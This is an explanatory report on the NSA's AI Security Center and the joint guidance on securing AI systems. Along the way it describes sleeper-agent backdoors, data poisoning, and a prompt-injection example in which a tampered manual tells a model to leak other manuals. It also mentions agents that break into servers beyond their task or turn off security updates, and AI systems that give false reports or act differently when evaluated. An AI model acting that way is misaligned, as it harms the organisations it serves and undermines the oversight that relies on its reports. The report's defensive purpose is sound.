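# The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and Whether Frontier AI Developers Can Trust It

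## The NSA's two missions and what frontier developers need to protect

The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced its Artificial Intelligence Security Center in September 2023 to secure the AI systems that the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors use. Frontier developers, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general AI models, face many of the same attackers and might want the same help. Some people are wary of the center because the NSA also intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks.

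### Two missions, one director

The NSA is part of the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since 2025) and has its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. One of its missions is signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals. On a web page archived in 2012, the NSA described this mission as collecting, processing and distributing information from foreign signals for intelligence and counterintelligence, and to support military operations. The other mission, then called information assurance and now called cybersecurity, is to keep foreign adversaries from gaining access to sensitive or classified US information.

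The defensive mission centers on National Security Systems, the government computer systems that handle classified, military or intelligence work. According to NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*, the agency also produces the codes that secure the country's weapons, provides secure communications to troops, and sets the protocols through which US forces share information with allies.

A case from the first week of December 2026 illustrates the defensive work. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics beneath some of the encryption used on the internet, and had reported them to the US government. On 2 December the NSA told operators of National Security Systems to immediately adopt post-quantum encryption, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the new standards do not share the weaknesses.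 *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and that they see no immediate threat to the public. If anyone can turn the weaknesses into a working attack, though, the discovery would also be very useful to the NSA staff who read foreign communications.

The director of the NSA, who is at the top of the center's chain of command, is also in charge of the people who break into foreign networks. The same officer commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, including attacks. Army General Joshua Rudd took up both posts on 20 March 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026). Matishak (2026) notes in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five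 'mission centers'* that the two organizations share resources and a campus. The NSA also has its own elite hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, which dates from the 1990s and which the agency recently revived.

### What a state would steal

A frontier developer's most compact valuable asset is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes months and a great deal of computing, but they are stored as a file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on other machines without paying the developer, following its usage rules or being monitored by it, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

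Developers also have training methods, customer data and unreleased models worth taking. The training methods (code, data recipes and the results of failed experiments) would help a rival build its next model. Customers upload contracts, source code and private questions, which interest an intelligence service for the same reason that email does.

The Cipher Brief's opinion essay *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* treats unreleased models as the most valuable target because they are more capable than anything on sale. A Chinese thief could use one to find flaws in American networks or to speed up AI research and catch up faster. The thief could also train smaller, cheaper models with it, and so get around US export controls on advanced chips. The essay also raises the risk of sabotage. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that behave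 well under evaluation and maliciously later, and an intruder with access to a training run might try to plant something similar in a system intended for the US military.

When the essay was written, the hacking ability of AI models had mostly been shown in research demonstrations. That changed in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic judged too dangerous for public release. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that roughly 50 organizations received access, and that the model found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system, and built 181 usable attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) records that by October the company had widened access to such models to include security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers.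 Anyone who had stolen the weights in April could have used the model without Anthropic's approval.

Theft of weights differs from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* describes Chinese distillation of American models on an industrial scale. Distillation takes many queries but no break-in, and it produces an imitation. It works only on models the imitator can query, which is one reason an attacker would steal the weights of an unreleased model.

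The public record of losses at AI companies is too thin to show whether a company could keep out a state-level attacker, meaning a hacking group with the money, staff and patience of a major government's intelligence service. An essay in The Cipher Brief lists a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed design details, and a former Google employee whom US authorities charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. The essay does not report that a state took a model's weights in either case. Its stronger evidence is that Chinese operations have breached Microsoft, the State Department and US telecommunications companies, none of them an easy target, and that some experts think today's commercial products cannot protect any internet-connected system against a state.

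Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), at the research organization RAND, also question whether competing companies will voluntarily spend enough on security. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, they studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Of the four arrangements they compare, they rate only mandatory standards enforced by the government as high on security and able to defend against nation-state threats. They rate self-regulation with voluntary government help low, but think such help could strengthen particular defenses. They suggest the government could offer intelligence about attackers, vetting of staff, and penetration testing, in which friendly hackers look for a system's weak points by attacking it. Companies can hire penetration testers,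 but it is much harder for them to buy intelligence about a foreign spy service's plans, which the NSA's signals intelligence mission exists to collect.

### One flaw, two uses

Suppose the center sends an examiner to test the network of an AI company that, like thousands of other organizations, shares documents through a large vendor's server program. The examiner discovers that a carefully built request lets a stranger run commands on the server. The flaw is a "zero-day," meaning the vendor doesn't know about it and has no patch for it. Such discoveries are no longer rare. Renee Dudley and Doris Burke report in an August 2026 ProPublica story, republished on Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* page, that Mythos uncovered 90 "critical" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone.

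If the NSA tells the vendor about the flaw, the vendor can issue a fix that protects everyone who installs it, including the AI company, hospitals, banks, and the firms that supply the US military (the defense industrial base). The fix also protects foreign ministries and weapons laboratories that run the same program, so the NSA's hackers lose a way into them.

If the NSA keeps a flaw secret, its hackers can still use it to break into systems, and Cyber Command may use it in a war. Everyone else stays exposed without knowing it, including the company that let the examiner in. The NSA is betting that nobody else will find the flaw. If a Chinese team found it a month later, it could steal the company's weights using a flaw that the US government already knew about.

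The equities conflict is this choice between having a flaw fixed and keeping it secret to use against others. It arises only when other people use the same software. If the examiner finds that an administrator at the company has a weak password, the NSA loses nothing by pointing it out, because no foreign target shares that password. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, recall that some flaws were so dangerous that even the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the vendor.

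### How the government decides

The US government settles such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it set up in 2010. The outline below follows Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

In the server example, the NSA would submit a description of the flaw with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. A secretariat has one business day to notify the other members of a review board, including the CIA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. They have five days to report how either choice would affect their offensive or defensive operations. If they cannot agree, they vote. The NSA and Cyber Command both sit on the board, and the same person leads both.

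If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to do so. If the board decides to withhold it, the board reviews that decision every year. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a withheld flaw, the members have one business day to reconsider. The board can also compromise by warning only selected organizations or restricting how the government uses the flaw. A private warning would be a decent outcome for the AI company, but every other server running the program would remain vulnerable.

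A flaw is exempt from review only if an agency buys it under a non-disclosure agreement or a foreign government shares it under an understanding with the United States. Neither exemption covers a flaw that an NSA examiner finds at an AI company, so on paper the board would review it.

It is harder to judge how far to rely on the paper. Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that in the first years the NSA was the only agency that reviewed the flaws it held, and that it did so internally, without passing them up to the National Security Council. The public learned of the process in 2014, after researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software for websites. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and had exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this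 and revealed the process to support its denial. A revised charter in 2017 put the National Security Council in charge and changed the rules to favor disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews, but the published numbers are not enough to check that claim. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Ten of those were reconsiderations from earlier years, which means the board had previously chosen to keep them. ODNI gives no figure for the flaws still withheld, and it does not know how many of the 39 have been patched. A 2017 RAND study cited in *Zero Day* found that one set of flaws, which a private seller had made available to the government, generally stayed secret for seven years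 or more.

The process is set by policy rather than law, apart from a duty to report to Congress, so a president can change it without new legislation. AI adds to the pressure to change it, because models that find thousands of flaws produce more cases and make it more likely that a rival will find the same flaw. Healey and Daniel argue that the process has to change for this reason. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack, but, as *Policy Pulse* (2026) complained, it did not specify how flaws found by AI would reach defenders. In July the White House launched a clearinghouse for sharing and patching these flaws. Hale (2026), in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*, describes it as an attempt to centralize the work.

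### Three things a developer might hand over

People who argue about "access" for the NSA often mean different things by it, and the risks are not alike.

A developer might give the agency information about its defenses. This information could be extensive. The strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch, which they would place under the Commerce Department, includes a security plan, incident reports, quarterly risk reports, in-person inspections and the results of government penetration tests. Even without receiving a model, an examiner with all this would know how the network is set up, who can reach the weights, and which weaknesses the company has not yet fixed. The same information would help an intruder break in. The developer could not take that knowledge back from the examiner and could only make it out of date by rebuilding its defenses.

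By running a model, the agency can learn a lot about what the model can do but very little about how the company guards it. Developers already grant this access to CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian center for testing AI models. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements, that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that some testing can take place in classified settings. The agency could also use models in its own work. Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, argues that the NSA and Cyber Command need models from every American AI company because nobody knows which will be best at finding and exploiting flaws. As long as a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can log the queries, limit them or cut them off.

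With a copy of the weights, the agency could run the model indefinitely out of the developer's sight, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. The copy would also give foreign intelligence services another place to steal the weights from. In classified facilities, running a model is hard to separate from holding its weights, because a model that runs on the government's machines must have its weights there in some form. Whether the agency effectively holds them then depends largely on who controls the encryption keys.

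To get the center's main offer, help with security, a developer would mostly have to share information about its defenses. It would be showing its weak points to an agency that may know more than anyone else about how states break into systems, partly because the agency does so itself. The developer could not see how the NSA used that information. If an examiner found a flaw in the developer's software and the government decided to keep it secret, the developer might never learn of either. Trust therefore depends on whether anything besides the agency's word would stop it from using what the center learns for purposes other than defense. That safeguard could be a real barrier between the NSA's defenders and its intelligence collectors, or an outsider with the power to check.

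## The center's founding, legal basis and new name

General Paul Nakasone, who was about to step down as NSA director and commander of US Cyber Command, announced the center on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington. According to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), the announcement followed an NSA study that identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. The study seems to have covered more than that. Matishak's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* reports that the NSA and Cyber Command had each just finished reviewing how they would use AI themselves, and that one of the findings was a "clear need" to work on AI security.

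Nakasone argued that the military and its suppliers were buying and building AI quickly, and that foreign adversaries would soon start looking for weaknesses in it. He thought the NSA should protect it because the agency already manages the security of National Security Systems across the government and has close ties to the defense industrial base. In 2023 he said the agency expected attacks on American AI systems. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center's web page, now states as fact that adversaries are using and testing tools against such systems, but gives no examples.

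### What the center does

Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* has the fullest account of the tasks Nakasone set for the center. It would draw on foreign intelligence and contribute to guidelines, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for AI security. Its goal would be the secure development and adoption of AI in National Security Systems and the defense industrial base. Other parts of the agency already did much of this work, and the center brought it together, as Clark (2023) explained in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. Nakasone said the center would work with US industry, the national laboratories, universities, the rest of the intelligence community and "select foreign partners".

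The plan's end goal concerns the government's own systems and those of its suppliers, so a frontier developer clearly falls within it only when it sells to the military. But Nakasone also promised that the center would help companies understand and counter threats to their intellectual property, and said the country had to stop foreign actors from stealing its AI capabilities. That promise is the relevant part of the announcement for a company worried about its model weights, but it was also the vaguest part. Nakasone did not say what help a company would get or what it would have to show the NSA in return.

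The center is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which the NSA opened around 2020 to work with private companies. The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts* describes the Collaboration Center as an unclassified hub where government and private experts exchange information about hacking threats, often in real time. It also offers free services to military suppliers. An NSA release of 1 October 2026 lists help finding systems a company has exposed to the internet, a filter that blocks connections to known malicious addresses, and NSA intelligence about threats to the industry.

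In 2024, an NSA official described a more involved case, as reported by The Washington Times (2024). The agency learned that foreign hackers were targeting a capability sold by one of the Collaboration Center's partner companies. It bought one of the devices and had its technical experts examine it, while also working with four companies to reduce the threat and deal with the vulnerability. This is roughly the kind of help a frontier developer would hope for, since the warning began with the NSA's knowledge of the attackers. It also shows how a defensive partnership can lead NSA experts to study a flaw in a commercial product.

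### "Learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing"

Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing," and the center still uses the phrase.

A system can learn the wrong thing if someone tampers with its training data. Suppose an army trains a model to recognize vehicles in drone footage, and an enemy adds a few thousand pictures of missile launchers labeled "bus." The finished model may then overlook real launchers, even though nobody has touched the model itself. According to NSA, the center released joint guidance on the security of training data in May 2025.

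Doing the wrong thing is mostly a problem with agents, AI models that carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent told to test one server might find a flaw in a second and break into that too. An NSA release of 20 October 2026 gives this sort of break-in as an example of "control incidents," in which agents take significant actions outside the user's intent.

A military supplier might give a chatbot access to its contracts so that employees can ask questions about them. The chatbot reveals the wrong thing if a stranger talks it into repeating a confidential clause. An agent also reveals the wrong thing if it copies sensitive files to an outside system, even if nobody tricked it into doing so.

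The phrase fits the theft of weights badly, because all three verbs describe the behavior of a working system, and a thief can copy a file of weights regardless of how the model behaves. The longer definition on the center's page does cover theft, along with attacks and damage, and it extends to training data, models, their abilities and every stage of their development. The page presents this as an extension of ordinary secure software development, which also tries to protect a program while people are still writing it.

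In 2023 Nakasone talked about foreign adversaries. The October 2026 release also covers control incidents, which need no adversary because the agent can cause the harm by itself during a test. The NSA founded the center to protect AI systems from spies and saboteurs, and the center now also advises organizations on what to do when an AI system is the intruder.

### Section 6504

For its first year, the center existed at the discretion of the NSA's director. Congress gave it a basis in law in December 2024 with *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets US defense policy. The section gave the director 90 days to establish an Artificial Intelligence Security Center within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Because the NSA already had one, the practical effect was to make it harder to close.

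Section 6504 sets no end date for the center, but the director may close it from 23 December 2027, three years after President Biden signed the act. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report that explains the decision and covers the center's effectiveness, its priority and the trade-offs in resources. The director does not need the committees' approval. The law also requires the center to be part of the Collaboration Center, whose future became unclear in the NSA reorganization that Matishak reported in September 2026.

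The section gives the center two specific functions. The first is to develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence." The law defines this as techniques for extracting information about an AI system's behavior or characteristics, or for learning to manipulate it, in order to undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one. The second is to promote secure AI adoption among managers of National Security Systems and companies in the defense industrial base. The section also allows "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate."

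"Counter-artificial intelligence" doesn't obviously include an ordinary break-in that ends with stolen weights. Weights are arguably "characteristics" of a system, and copying them undermines its confidentiality. But the drafters seem to have had in mind attackers who probe a model, for example by sending it thousands of queries to work out how it responds. The uncertainty matters little in practice because the final clause is so broad that a director could call examining frontier developers' networks an appropriate function of the center.

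Section 6504, the founding statute, does not give the center any power over companies. The center cannot use it to inspect a developer, demand documents or see a model, so a developer that works with the center under this section does so voluntarily. The section also does not restrict what the NSA may do with information that a company hands over. It does not require the agency to keep that information from its intelligence collectors, and it does not assign an outside body to check how the agency uses the information. Other laws and internal policies may supply those protections.

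### What the Senate draft would have added

*Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), an earlier Senate draft from June 2024, was more ambitious. It set the same deadline, also placed the center within the Collaboration Center, and defined counter-artificial intelligence the same way. But the center's first function was to provide a research test bed, a secure computing environment in which people from outside the government could study the security of AI systems.

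Under the draft, developers could have chosen to make proprietary models available in the test bed, and the NSA's director could have offered them incentives through contracts to do so. Researchers from universities and private companies could then have worked on the models at a subsidized price, under terms set by the director. The director could have restricted what they published only as needed to protect classified information or the developer's proprietary information. Other federal agencies could also have used the test bed if they covered the cost.

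The draft also required the center to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the predecessor of CAISI, and required the director to use infrastructure from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as far as practicable. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the second requirement might have become hard to carry out within weeks.

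Congress kept none of these provisions in section 6504. Under the draft, independent researchers with a right to publish could have tested models themselves, and the public could have compared their findings with the NSA's judgments. The researchers could not have checked how the agency handled a company's secrets, because the draft gave them access to models and not to the NSA. But the draft might also have required developers to place their most valuable models, possibly including the weights, in an environment run by an intelligence agency.

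At least some of this coordination happened anyway. The NSA released its October 2026 guidance on control incidents together with CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks. But the center has no legal duty to keep coordinating.

### Partnerships with a few companies

The September 2024 *Washington Times* article is the most informative public account of the center's dealings with frontier developers. Kristina Walter, who had taken over the Collaboration Center that June, told the newspaper that the center's approach to AI would differ from its approach to cybersecurity firms, more than 1,000 of which it had enlisted. It wanted a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies," chosen for their likely effect on national security.

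Walter described an exchange in which information would flow mainly from the agency to the companies. The NSA would tell them what it knew about states attacking or misusing AI systems, so that the companies could disrupt the activity on their own platforms. The companies could do what they wanted with the information. But she also said the partnerships helped the NSA "better understand the malicious activity," which suggests that the companies would pass on information about the attacks they saw. She planned to publish joint advisories with them as well.

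She was firm that the Collaboration Center's work with private companies had no role in American offensive cyber operations. This is the assurance a developer would most want, and it came from the official in charge, but she gave it in a newspaper interview, and a successor could drop it without telling anyone. Signals intelligence is also a different activity from an offensive operation, and her reported statement does not address whether the NSA's intelligence collectors could learn from what companies share.

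Walter would not name the companies. *The Washington Times* thought they were easy to guess and pointed out that Nakasone had joined OpenAI's board after retiring from the NSA. Walter replied that her team had not dealt with him "in his capacity on the board." The newspaper also mentioned Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as possible participants because the State Department was about to meet them and OpenAI at the United Nations, which is weak evidence of a partnership with the NSA.

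There is better evidence that the people concerned know each other. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Convening to Act* (2025), the agenda for a conference on AI in national security, lists a March 2025 panel on AI threats with the heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic and a security director from Amazon's cloud business. The chief of the AI Security Center was the moderator. Appearing on a panel together doesn't commit anyone to sharing network diagrams, and it doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic had become a partner.

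### Who has run it

The moderator was Tahira Mammen, who became acting chief in December 2023, according to INSA's short biography, *Tahira Mammen*. The conference agenda lists her as chief, without "acting." She joined the NSA in 2005 through a program for mathematicians and directed cybersecurity at the agency's Texas site before moving to the center.

She had also spent more than a decade in computer network operations, a term that can cover both defending networks and breaking into them. The biography does not specify which she did. Such a career is useful preparation for the job, and the center itself advertises a "hacker mindset." But it means that any separation between the NSA's defenders and its collectors cannot depend on the two groups having different backgrounds.

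Public records don't clearly show who was running the center by late 2026. The posts above it have changed hands several times. General Timothy Haugh, who succeeded Nakasone, was still praising the center in September 2024 for its value in protecting intellectual property and defending models "to ensure that they're being used properly," as Clark reported in *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*. The NSA later went almost a year without permanent leadership and lost thousands of career staff as the Trump administration pressed it to shrink. General Joshua Rudd took over in March 2026.

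*The Record* reported that year that the agency had chosen Bruce Jones, a career NSA official, to head the Collaboration Center. David Imbordino, the acting head of the cybersecurity directorate, became its permanent chief. By then the Collaboration Center was working with 1,900 private organizations. Darren Turner, the NSA's executive director, described it and the AI Security Center as being at the forefront of the agency's work, and in the same remarks said that "a good defense is a strong offense." He then talked about securing networks, so it would be unfair to read the remark as a plan to use the partnerships for hacking. But Walter had separated the two much more sharply in 2024.

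This turnover is a practical problem for developers. Much of what the public knows about the terms of cooperation comes from officials' statements, and Nakasone, Haugh and Walter no longer hold the posts in which they made theirs.

### The change of name

In October 2026 the NSA began calling the unit the Super Intelligence Security Center because of a new executive order. President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). It directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other official documents.

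The NSA appears to have complied between 1 and 20 October, judging by two releases on its website. The first, which is about encryption, still had "Artificial Intelligence Security Center" in its menu of links. The second used the new name in both the menu and the text. CAISI also changed its name, and appears in the later release as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

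The order defines "Super Intelligence" to include everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, down to simple systems that make predictions or recommendations. Outside government, the term usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The center has not started studying superintelligence in that sense. On its page, the center now claims "decades-long SI expertise" for the NSA, which makes sense only if "SI" replaced "AI" in the old text.

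The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that despite the order, existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless somebody amends them. Section 6504 therefore still requires an "Artificial Intelligence Security Center," and the center's functions are the same. That could change, because the order asks the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of super intelligence to Congress. For now, people looking for the center's documents have to search under both names, and Giella found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI."

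### What the NSA has not published

The public has never known how large the center is. Nakasone did not say in 2023 how large it might grow, who would lead it or when it would be fully operational. Its web page doesn't list its staff numbers, budget or partners. Section 6504 sets no funding level and requires a report to Congress only if the director wants to close the center. Haugh said in 2024 that the center was paying dividends, but he gave no figures that could be used to test the claim.

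Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a list of partners would show foreign intelligence services which companies receive NSA warnings. Walter, however, did not think this would make the companies much less safe. When asked whether working with the NSA made them targets, she said hostile states were already attacking them because of their importance.

Without these numbers, it is hard to tell what the center could do for a frontier developer, especially because thousands of people have left the NSA since the center opened. A staff of twenty could write guidance and pass on warnings, but it could hardly examine the networks of several large companies in depth. Without a list of partners, a developer deciding whether to give the center access does not know which competitors have already done so, and cannot ask them whether the NSA kept its word.

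## What the joint guidance asks of organizations that run AI

The center publishes its advice, although it keeps its partnerships secret. Since April 2024 the NSA has worked with other agencies on at least four long documents about securing AI, and the center is a named author of three of them. Anyone can follow the advice without dealing with the NSA. The documents are also the best public evidence of the center's technical judgment.

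### The center's first publication

The center's first release was NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), an 11-page set of recommendations published on 15 April 2024, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA offers advice to strengthen AI system security*. The center led the work. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists the center as the publisher and CISA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity centers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as collaborators. Those four countries and the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

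NSA (2024) said the guidance was meant to support owners of National Security Systems and military suppliers that run AI systems built by somebody else. It is suited to organizations that run such a system on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially if they expect serious attackers. It does not apply to a company whose employees use a chatbot on the developer's servers. For advice on designing and developing AI, the agencies refer readers to *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners published in 2023.

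The agencies reason that "models are software," so most of what protects an ordinary server also protects a model. Much of the document is therefore standard network security advice. The parts specific to AI cover model files, inputs and weights.

### From purchase to retirement

Suppose a company that repairs radars for the Navy wants a model to answer its technicians' questions about maintenance manuals. The manuals are sensitive, so the company won't send them to a public chatbot. It buys a model from an outside developer, receives the weights as files, and runs the model on a server in its own building.

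Before the files arrive, the agencies would have the contractor demand a threat model from the developer, an account of who might attack the system and how, and consider its own security needs when it draws up the contract. The contractor should also check where the training data came from, if the developer will provide a list. Someone who slipped false examples into the data could have made the model unreliable on certain topics (data poisoning) or given it a hidden behavior that a particular phrase sets off (a backdoor). The person responsible for the company's cybersecurity should also be responsible for the AI system's. Otherwise the repair department might run a server that the security staff have never looked at.

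Next the contractor sets up a hardened virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software, to run the model, so that an attacker who takes over the model's program does not also get into the payroll system. A firewall lets the machine connect only to addresses on an approved list. The contractor patches its graphics chips as well as its ordinary software, because attackers can exploit flaws in either. Technicians log in with something like a physical security key, which defeats attacks that use fake login pages. The agencies also want the contractor to assume that someone has already broken in, an approach known as zero trust. The contractor therefore watches its network for intruders and keeps a quick way to block a suspicious user or cut off all incoming connections.

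When the files arrive, the contractor computes a cryptographic hash of each one, a short string that changes if anyone alters any part of the file. If the hash matches the value the developer signed, nobody changed the file in transit. A match doesn't rule out tampering before the developer signed the file, so the contractor first opens the model in an isolated development area and scans it for malicious code, which some file formats can carry. The agencies recommended scanners made for AI models "if and when available," a sign of how immature such tools were in 2024.

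After adapting the model to the manuals, the contractor tests it with inputs designed to make it fail. Neither the scan nor the tests would reliably expose a "sleeper agent" like those researchers have built. The bad behavior is in the weights, which a code scanner does not check, and the testers would see it only if they happened to trigger it.

The technicians reach the model through an interface on the company network. The contractor requires every user and program to prove its identity there, and it encrypts the traffic. It also checks the model's inputs for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a tampered manual from a supplier might contain a line telling the model to add passages from other manuals to its answers.

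The interface should return only what the task requires. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct pieces of a model's training data by studying its outputs (model inversion). An interface that returns only an answer gives the attacker less to study than one that also returns the probability of every word.

The agencies recommend the strongest protection for the weights. The contractor encrypts them on disk and keeps the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing secrets, so that a thief who copies the disk gets nothing usable. It keeps the storage in a highly restricted part of the network. Two authorized people must act together to reach the weights, which stops a lone insider or a hacker with one administrator's account. The agencies also suggest, "as feasible," disabling communication hardware that the machine doesn't need and guarding against attackers who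 infer secrets from its physical emissions.

These precautions mostly benefit the developer. The contractor, a radar repair company, did not pay to train the model, and its copy would keep working even if a spy copied the weights from its server. A developer that sells its weights therefore depends on every customer to protect them carefully.

The contractor gives people only the access their jobs require. The agencies prefer access rules based on several attributes, such as a person's job, device and location, to rules based on the job alone. Administrators use dedicated workstations, which makes it harder for a malicious email attachment to reach the system's controls.

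The contractor also logs inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and sets up automatic alerts. Thousands of nearly identical questions in an hour could be a sign of the "counter-artificial intelligence" in section 6504. The contractor backs up the logs to storage that nobody can alter, because an intruder may try to erase them.

Before the technicians start using the system, outside experts audit it and try to break in, looking for weaknesses the contractor's staff missed. When the developer releases a new version, the contractor repeats the full set of accuracy, performance and security tests before installing it. The contractor also keeps the last good version in case the update is faulty or compromised.

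Three years later the contractor retires the model, but a thief could still use a copy left on a discarded drive. The 2024 guidance has one short item on deletion, which recommends destroying models and keys so that nobody can recover them. The agencies want this to happen automatically at the end of any process that exposes models or data, so the contractor should have been deleting test copies all along.

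The advice on deletion can conflict with the advice to keep backups that nobody can change. The contractor can satisfy both by archiving only encrypted copies and then destroying the keys, which makes the copies unreadable.

### Poisoned data

The contractor could check that nobody had altered its model files, but it had to take the developer's word about the data used to train them. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the center also led, addressed that gap a year later. NSA (2025) announced it in the center's name on 22 May. CISA, the FBI and the Australian, British and New Zealand centers co-wrote it, but Canada's center, which had co-written the 2024 guidance, did not.

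Poisoning a large dataset can be cheap. Some collections of training images are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains in those addresses expire. Whoever buys an expired domain can put new pictures at an address already on the list. The agencies estimate that about $1,000 would often buy enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively, and that $60 might be enough in some cases. The people who compile the list can defend against this by publishing a hash of every picture, so that users can discard any picture that has changed.

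Wikipedia has a different weakness. It publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so a vandal can make a false edit just before a snapshot, when no one has time to correct it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. They suggest taking the pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them.

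Data gathered from the open web is riskier, because no one curates it and there is no original version to compare it with. To make an attack harder, a developer could accept a picture's caption only when the same pairing appears on many websites, since an attacker would then have to corrupt many of them. The agencies advise organizations that can't check such data properly not to use it for now. Frontier developers train on enormous amounts of web text, so they would find this advice very hard to follow strictly.

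The rest of the document includes ten general practices, most of them familiar from other kinds of data security. They include encrypting data, limiting access to it, recording where it came from in a ledger that nobody can rewrite, and wiping drives before reuse. The agencies also recommend quantum-resistant digital signatures for training data.

The 2025 guidance asks more of developers than the 2024 guidance did. The agencies want developers of foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. They advise customers to be cautious about a model without this assurance. But they concede that it is "impractical to prescribe precise methods" for filtering bad data at this scale. The certificate is also weak protection against a state, because it covers only known problems. A developer could sign it honestly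 after a foreign service had poisoned the data undetected.

The agencies suggest using the speed of a change to tell poisoning from data drift, in which a model slowly becomes less accurate as the world changes. They say gradual decline is more likely to be drift and a sudden change is more likely to be an attack. This makes sense for clumsy attacks, but it may mislead organizations in other cases, because a patient attacker could imitate drift and a backdoor need not change a model's measured performance until someone triggers it.

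### Agents with too much access

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the next document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security centers also took part, and NSA (2026) announced on 30 April that it was joining them in releasing the guidance. The document lists the NSA as a whole as an author, rather than the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), this was the first Five Eyes cybersecurity guidance specifically about AI agents.

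If the radar company lets its model order spare parts, the model becomes an agent, and attackers have a new reason to manipulate it. The agencies describe a similar case in which an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

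The joint guidance first recommends limiting the agent's access. The agent should have its own cryptographic identity, only the permissions it needs for the current task, and credentials that soon expire. The system should check those permissions at every request, not just when the agent starts up, because an attacker could otherwise exploit an outdated approval. The agent should not be able to write to the logs of its own actions. A person should approve any action with a large or irreversible effect, and people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

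The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behavior, structure, and accountability. The 2024 guidance barely covered behavior risks, in which an agent can do damage without an attacker. For example, an agent told to keep a server running as long as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have given false information or behaved differently during evaluations, so they recommend comparing an agent's reports with independent records of its actions.

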